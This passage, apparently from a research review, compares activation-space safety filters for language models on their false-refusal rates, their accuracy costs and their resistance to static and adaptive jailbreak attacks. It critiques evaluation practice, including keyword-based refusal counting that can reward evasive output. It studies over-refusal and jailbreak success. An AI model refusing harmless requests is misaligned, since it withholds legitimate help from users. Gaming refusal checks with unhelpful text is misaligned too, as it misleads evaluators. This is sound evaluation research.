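The main difference from BarrierSteer is the labels. Jiang and colleagues collected responses to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts. They labeled answers to harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones as good, and training gives their states low energy. Refusals of harmless prompts and answers to harmful ones are labeled bad and get high energy. In the toy model, this adds (0, 1), a false refusal, to the bad examples. The network then has to learn that refusing is right at the harmful end of the scale and wrong at the harmless end, which no single straight boundary can represent.

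The table shows the results on ORB-H, a hard set of 264 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, and on 512 harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered, before → after | Harmful requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 → 82.6 | 10.7 → 9.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 → 78.4 | 1.6 → 2.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95.5 → 97.2 | 61.5 → 54.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0 → 80.6 | 28.3 → 23.9 |
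| Qwen3 14B | 81.1 → 84.8 | 20.1 → 18.9 |

With ELS, Llama 3.1 answered about 67 more of the 264 harmless prompts, an increase far too large to be explained by sampling error. Its compliance with a second set of 100 harmful requests stayed at 10%. In Jiang and colleagues' test with adversarial versions of HarmBench requests, the attack success rate fell from 65.4% to 28.9%.

Responses counted as refusals if they matched a list of phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", both in the training data and in the false-refusal tests. ELS could therefore score better by making the model avoid those phrases while remaining unhelpful. If that were its only effect, harmful requests would also have appeared to succeed more often, but on four of the five models they didn't. Some of the extra responses counted as answers may still be evasive or poor.

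Surprisingly, ELS also left scores on MMLU and ARC (a set of school science questions) unchanged to one decimal place on all five models. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to ordinary prompts lying in low-energy regions, where the correction is negligible. But the size of the correction depends on how steeply the energy changes, not on how low it is, and ELS has no trigger to switch the correction off. The energy may be flat around exam questions, but it would be worth confirming that the correction was active during those tests. A version of ELS trained on different data answered 83.7% of ORB-H and lost 1.4 points on MMLU.

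### Is the trade-off fixed?

An operator who weakens a trained filter's correction or loosens its threshold to reduce false refusals usually lets more attacks through. This trade-off differs greatly between filters. *PatchBench* found that on Llama 8B, AlphaSteer, AdaSteer and the always-on vector all refused about 88% of the harmful prompts, but preservation ranged from 48% to 74%.

ELS suggests that a filter can reduce both false refusals and answers to harmful questions. This is possible because the unfiltered model makes both mistakes, and a test that separates harmful from harmless better than the model's own safety training does can correct both. BarrierSteer could in principle use the same labels as ELS, with false refusals among its unsafe examples.

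Activation-space filters cannot resolve every ambiguous prompt. A would-be poisoner and a parent who has found an open bottle of weedkiller could both ask how much of it is dangerous. If they use the same words and nothing earlier in the conversation tells them apart, the model has the same hidden state for both, so a filter that reads only that state cannot block one request and allow the other. Whoever configures the filter has to decide whether it is worse to refuse the parent or to answer the poisoner.

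CAST can make a model refuse more harmless requests or fewer. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with ORB-H by 13 points. In *PatchBench*, it raised the same model's refusal rate on the benign neighbours by 26 points. Presumably the first set-up steered the model away from refusal and the second steered it towards refusal.

### Borderline prompts and ordinary traffic

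In tests by Jiang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B without a filter refused 42.7% of the prompts in ORB-H, 14.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 1.4% of the prompts in OKTest. All three sets contain harmless requests that models are liable to refuse, and Jiang and colleagues used the same scoring rule for each. The thirtyfold range comes from the choice of prompts, so none of these figures is the model's general false-refusal rate.

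The measured refusal rate depends on the evaluation method, even when the prompts are the same. Llama 2 7B without a filter refused 41.6% of XSTest's safe prompts according to Tran and colleagues, and 86.4% according to Jiang and colleagues. Matching against a list of phrases counts "I'm sorry to hear about your slugs" as a refusal, whereas a judge model might not. Different system prompts could also account for part of the gap.

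To estimate the effect on ordinary users, an operator needs to know how often borderline questions occur. If they make up a share s of requests, the overall change in refusals is

$$s\,\Delta_{\text{borderline}} + (1-s)\,\Delta_{\text{other}}.$$

If 1% of requests resemble those in XSTest and BarrierSteer raises refusals on them by four percentage points, as it did on Gemma, the filter would cause four extra refusals per 10,000 requests. If it also made the model refuse another 0.1% of the remaining requests, that would add about ten more. XSTest can't measure those ten because it contains no ordinary requests. At a pest-control company, half of customers' questions might be borderline, and the same four-point rise would then cause 200 extra refusals per 10,000 requests.

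## How published evaluations report the costs

An operator needs published rates to estimate the extra refusals in ordinary traffic. The two tables below list what seven papers measured. A row named after a method covers the paper that introduced it, and the row for Herbster and colleagues covers their work on steering towards honesty and compassion. "Not found" means that no such figure turned up, though the researchers may have measured it.

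| Paper | Text quality | Multiple-choice and free-form tasks | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaP | MT-Bench; a remark on incoherent text under attack | MMLU | no dedicated test found |
| BarrierSteer | MT-Bench, on Gemma only | MMLU and GSM8K; three more tests on Gemma | XSTest, 250 safe prompts |
| CAST | not found | not found | refusals of harmless prompts |
| AdaSteer | AlpacaEval | not found | XSTest and OKTest |
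| AlphaSteer | AlpacaEval | MATH and GSM8K | XSTest |
| Herbster and colleagues | coherence, repetition, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval | MMLU | not found |
| *PatchBench* | not found | MMLU | 500 benign neighbours per model |

| Paper | Trigger rate on harmless text | Costs at several strengths | Repeated runs | Largest; newest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaP | not found | not found | five for attacks; no spread found for MMLU | Ministral-8B; the same |
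| BarrierSteer | not found | seven strengths on four models | up to five | Gemma-2-9B; Ministral-8B |
| CAST | not found | not found | not found | size not found; 2024 or earlier |
| AdaSteer | has no trigger | not found | not found | Gemma-2-9B; Qwen2.5 7B |
| AlphaSteer | has no trigger | yes | not found | Gemma-2-9B; Qwen2.5 7B |
| Herbster and colleagues | not found | yes | not found | Llama 3.3 70B; Qwen3.6-27B |
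| *PatchBench* | not found | not found | not found | Llama-4-Scout, 109B; the same |

No row has a trigger rate on harmless text, although SaP, BarrierSteer and CAST all depend on a trigger. The omission is odd because the filter already computes the test, so counting triggers only requires saving the results. For AdaSteer and AlphaSteer, which have no on-off switch, the equivalent figure would be the average distance they move a harmless state.

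The published tests of SaP and BarrierSteer also cover only models released in 2024 or earlier, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. None of these models writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

### How a cost goes unseen

A benchmark will show little damage if the filter rarely affects it. With CAST, for example, Llama's MMLU score barely changed, but the model refused many more benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. The trigger rate on the benchmark would show whether a flat score meant that the filter's corrections were harmless or that the filter made none.

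An average over models can hide a loss concentrated in one of them. Across the four models that Tran and colleagues tested, mean GSM8K accuracy fell from 46.1% to 42.5% with BarrierSteer. Their separate results for each model show that Qwen2's score halved, while no other model lost as much as two points.

*PatchBench* also reports results for each model separately. Each model has its own prompts, so an average across models would be hard to interpret. Cyber requests make up 58% of the failures collected from Llama 3.1 8B, while crime, fraud and abuse make up 54% of those from Qwen2.5 3B. CAST preserved more benign neighbours on Qwen than on Llama, and the difference in topics could explain part of that gap.

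If researchers choose the filter's strength on the test data, the reported costs also look smaller than a new user should expect. Suppose that seven settings all have a true refusal rate of 30%, and that each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of the seven measurements will be about 26% on average, so researchers who pick that setting will report a refusal rate about 4 points too low.

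Tran and colleagues justify α = 0.01 by its results on the same attacks, refusal test and accuracy tests as in their main table. But only the Qwen2 figures in that table match 0.01, and those for the other three models match 0.1. If the table used 0.01 throughout, adaptive attacks on Ministral would succeed 61% of the time instead of 20%, and its GSM8K score would be 53% instead of 63%. If it used 0.1 throughout, Qwen2 would refuse 60% of the harmless XSTest prompts instead of 29%. The table therefore shows each model at whichever of the two strengths makes it look better. This may be a labelling error, and readers can detect it only because Tran and colleagues published the full strength sweep for all four models, which few others have done.

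Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, avoided the problem by choosing strengths on 100 validation examples and testing on other data. *PatchBench* also tuned its methods on held-out data.

Counting refusals by keyword can make a damaged model look improved. Goyal and Daumé counted a response as compliant if it lacked refusal wording such as "I can not". By this count, a supervised steering vector, one of their five methods, raised Qwen2.5 7B's compliance with harmless requests from 84% to 88%. It also raised perplexity from about 4 to 16 and cut MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. Some of the additional compliant answers may have been poor text that contained no refusal wording. Goyal and Daumé's table shows the damage because they also measured fluency and accuracy, but the keyword count alone would have shown a small improvement.

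Comparisons between methods are misleading when one is tested at several strengths and the others at a single setting. Tran and colleagues ran BarrierSteer at seven strengths but added their fixed vector at a strength of 1 on every model. That strength barely affected static attacks on Ministral or Gemma, so the vector's high accuracy on those models doesn't show how much accuracy it would lose at a strength that stopped the attacks. They also ran Self Reminder, Circuit Breaker and ReFT-r1 in one configuration each. They tested SaP at five values of λ on Gemma, but reported no figures for the effect on fluency, usefulness or false refusals.

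### SaP's results in two papers

SaP's results also changed more than any other baseline's when a second group ran it. Chen and colleagues report that SaP cut average attack success on Llama 2 7B from 12.92% to 0.26%. When Tran and colleagues reran it, the average rose from 6.06% to 6.88%.

The averages differ partly because they include different attacks. Chen and colleagues averaged eight static attacks and one adaptive attack, which contributes more than half of the 12.92%. Tran and colleagues averaged nine static attacks and reported the adaptive one separately. The next table separates static and adaptive attacks for both papers and gives the success rate in percent, first without SaP and then with it.

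| Model | Static, original paper | Static, rerun | Adaptive, original paper | Adaptive, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.0 → 0.05 | 6.1 → 6.9 | 60 → 2 | 72 → 76 |
| Ministral-8B | 50.2 → 1.7 | 51.2 → 23.9 | 100 → 14 | 74 → 70 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 18.5 → 0.8 | 23.9 → 5.4 | 100 → 100 | 62 → 63 |

In the rerun, SaP still made static attacks less successful on Ministral and Qwen2, though a larger share succeeded than in the original paper. It no longer helped on Llama 2.

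Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to the data split. They trained on 320 of HarmBench's harmful behaviours and tested on the other 80. Chen and colleagues set aside a fifth of the attack strings from each training method, so the same harmful request could appear in both training and testing under different attacks. The 13.25% success rate they report for direct requests on the unfiltered Qwen2 supports this explanation, because it equals 53 out of the full set of 400 behaviours and could not come from a test on 80 prompts.

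A test on unfamiliar behaviours is stricter and closer to what an operator needs. But the split is probably not the whole explanation, because SaP also did far better against adaptive attacks on Llama 2 in the original paper. Chen and colleagues took the requests for those attacks from a separate collection, JailbreakBench, so repeated behaviours can explain that result only if the two collections overlap.

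In the rerun, Tran and colleagues also trained each polytope on all nine attack methods, whereas Chen and colleagues had used only the three that succeeded most against the given model. The rerun set λ to 2 for every model instead of using the original model-specific values, and its formula scales the distance term differently. It also cut the second weight on Qwen2 from 5,000 to 0.0001 and used training batches four times as large.

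The choice of training attacks may matter most on Llama 2. Most of the nine methods rarely succeed against it, so only 3.6% of the training tokens in the rerun came from harmful answers. A polytope trained on so few of these tokens may rarely trigger, which would fit Llama 2's score of 20.92% on GSM8K both with and without SaP. Repeating the original experiment with only the split changed would show how much the split contributes. Ideally a third group would do this, because each of these teams was testing its own method against rivals.

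Both papers report that SaP changed Llama 2's MMLU accuracy by only 0.1 points. SaP also stopped nearly every attack in the original paper, but it gave no protection in the rerun, where a filter that never fired would have done as well.

Where both filters reduce attacks, an operator can at least compare the added refusals with the drop in attack success. On Gemma, SaP raised XSTest refusals by 5.3 points and lowered static attack success by 11.5 points. BarrierSteer raised refusals by 4.0 points and lowered attack success by 19.5. SaP therefore added 4.6 points of refusals for every ten-point drop in attack success, while BarrierSteer added 2.1.

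### Comparison at matched safety or matched cost

A ratio of this kind is only a rough guide, because costs don't rise evenly with protection. A better comparison holds either safety or cost fixed. The evaluator can adjust each method until the same share of attacks succeeds and then compare the costs (matched safety), or adjust each method until the costs are equal and then compare the share of attacks that succeed (matched cost).

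Suppose that two invented methods, A and B, make a model refuse these shares of harmless requests.

| Attacks that still succeed | Refusals with A | Refusals with B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 6% |
| 20% | 4% | 7% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 5% | 35% | 12% |

If the paper on A reports only its second row and the paper on B only its last, A seems to cause a third as many refusals as B, 4% against 12%. When both filters hold attack success to 5%, the ranking reverses, because A then causes 35% refusals and B still causes 12%. A is still the better choice for an operator who can accept 20% attack success. Comparing the filters at equal refusal rates also favors A at one level and B at another. With refusals limited to 4%, A holds attack success to 20%, while B can't meet the limit at any strength shown. With a limit of 9%, B holds attack success to 10%, and A holds it to about 16% if its refusals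 rise evenly between the rows.

The sweep from Tran and colleagues allows one rough matched comparison using real data. On Ministral, BarrierSteer at its weakest setting let through 18% of static attacks and SaP let through 24%, with almost identical costs.

| Method on Ministral-8B | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks | XSTest refusals | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaP | 23.9 | 70.0 | 15.6 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
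| BarrierSteer, α = 0.001 | 18.2 | 74.4 | 15.8 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| BarrierSteer, α = 0.1 | 0.8 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 |

At similar safety, these data give no reason to think either filter has smaller side effects. The match in safety is loose because BarrierSteer's static figure in the second row varies by 25 points between runs. BarrierSteer can also provide much stronger protection, but this raises refusals by about five points and lowers each accuracy score by about two. SaP might offer a similar option at another setting, but nobody has published its side effects on Ministral at more than one setting.

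Static attacks are a poor basis for comparing filters at matched safety once a filter stops them all. On Gemma, static attacks have a success rate of zero at every BarrierSteer strength from 0.01 to 1, but MMLU accuracy falls from 71.8% to 65.3% over that range. Matching on static attacks would treat all these settings as equally safe despite the difference in accuracy. Matching on adaptive attacks avoids this problem, but those results are noisier and need more runs.

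Matching methods on damage is easier, because researchers can set a limit before comparing them. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues set limits on perplexity and MMLU losses, and Herbster and colleagues set a minimum for coherence. But a method can stay within these limits and still do damage that the chosen tests don't measure.

### General abilities, related behaviour and robustness

Goyal and Daumé, whose paper appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026, offer a way to check whether an evaluation has looked in enough places. They call an intervention specific if it changes only the property it is meant to change, and they divide specificity into three parts. For each part they take some measure m and compute

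$$\Delta = m(\text{steered model}) - m(\text{original model}),$$

with the measure arranged so that a negative value means damage.

General specificity covers fluency and unrelated tasks, measured with perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K. Control specificity covers behaviour closely related to the target. Robust specificity covers whether that related behaviour is preserved when the inputs change.

One of the two test cases concerns models that ignore a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned in training. The target behaviour is following the document, the related behaviour is answering correctly from memory when there is no document, and the robustness test adds an irrelevant or misleading document. Steering made the models more faithful to relevant documents and left their answers from memory largely intact. It also made them more likely to be misled by irrelevant documents, which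 testing only the target and related behaviours would not have revealed.

Their other case is false refusals, and it carries a general warning that steering a model to refuse less can also weaken its safety.

Goyal and Daumé used this scheme to review 12 earlier papers on steering. Eight checked general abilities, five by measuring the coherence of the text and three by using benchmark scores. Two looked at related behaviour, one only in part. None tested robustness in this sense.

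The same questions apply to a safety filter. The target effect is stopping harmful answers, and the related behaviour is answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Robustness would then mean still answering those requests when they arrive in an unfamiliar form, such as another language, a long document or the tenth turn of a conversation. An adaptive attack instead tests whether the filter still stops harmful answers, which Goyal and Daumé treat as a separate question.

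By that standard, even the better evaluations of false refusals are incomplete. XSTest consists of single English sentences. *PatchBench* translates its harmful prompts but none of its benign neighbours. A filter could pass both tests and still refuse the slug question in Portuguese.

The framework identifies which costs to measure, but researchers still have to decide how large a loss matters. Goyal and Daumé describe general abilities as largely preserved because only one method on one model showed a statistically significant loss. On Llama 3.1 8B, though, two methods lowered MMLU accuracy by 7 and 8 points from a baseline of 55%. If the 500 questions are treated as independent observations, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points. One or two drops of that size could occur by chance across 20 combinations of method and model, but they are larger than most of the costs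 debated in other papers. A range of plausible losses would be more useful to an operator than a result labeled "not significant".

### The smallest useful set of measurements

A reader could judge a filter from five measurements, each taken twice on the same prompts, once with the filter on and once with its code installed but the correction switched off. Using the second run as the baseline would rule out the kind of doubt raised about Qwen2's arithmetic.

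1. The share of harmless tokens and of harmless answers that trigger the filter, and how far it moves them.
2. Accuracy on one task with written working, with a separate count of answers that the grader couldn't use.
3. The number of harmless prompts newly refused and newly answered, counted separately for ordinary requests and for benign neighbours that include some long and non-English ones.
4. The share of those answers that are garbled, repetitive or off the point, according to a judge whose verdicts people have checked on a sample.
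5. The success rate of an adaptive attack on behaviours that the filter never met in training.

The list omits MMLU and perplexity. Both take little compute and are worth having, but each has missed damage that the listed measurements would catch.

Researchers need to report results for at least three strengths, so that readers can make matched comparisons, and for at least three retrained filters, because BarrierSteer's side effects varied so much between training runs. They should choose the recommended strength on separate data and report each model's results in its own row.

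This is feasible for models of the size used in most of these papers. Tran and colleagues report that, on two H200 graphics processors, each model takes under 10 minutes for XSTest, 30 to 40 minutes for the adaptive attack, and one to three hours for MMLU and GSM8K together. Running those tests on all nine combinations of three strengths and three retrained filters would take roughly 15 to 35 hours. Longer prompts and the judge would add to that, but the trigger count would add almost nothing.
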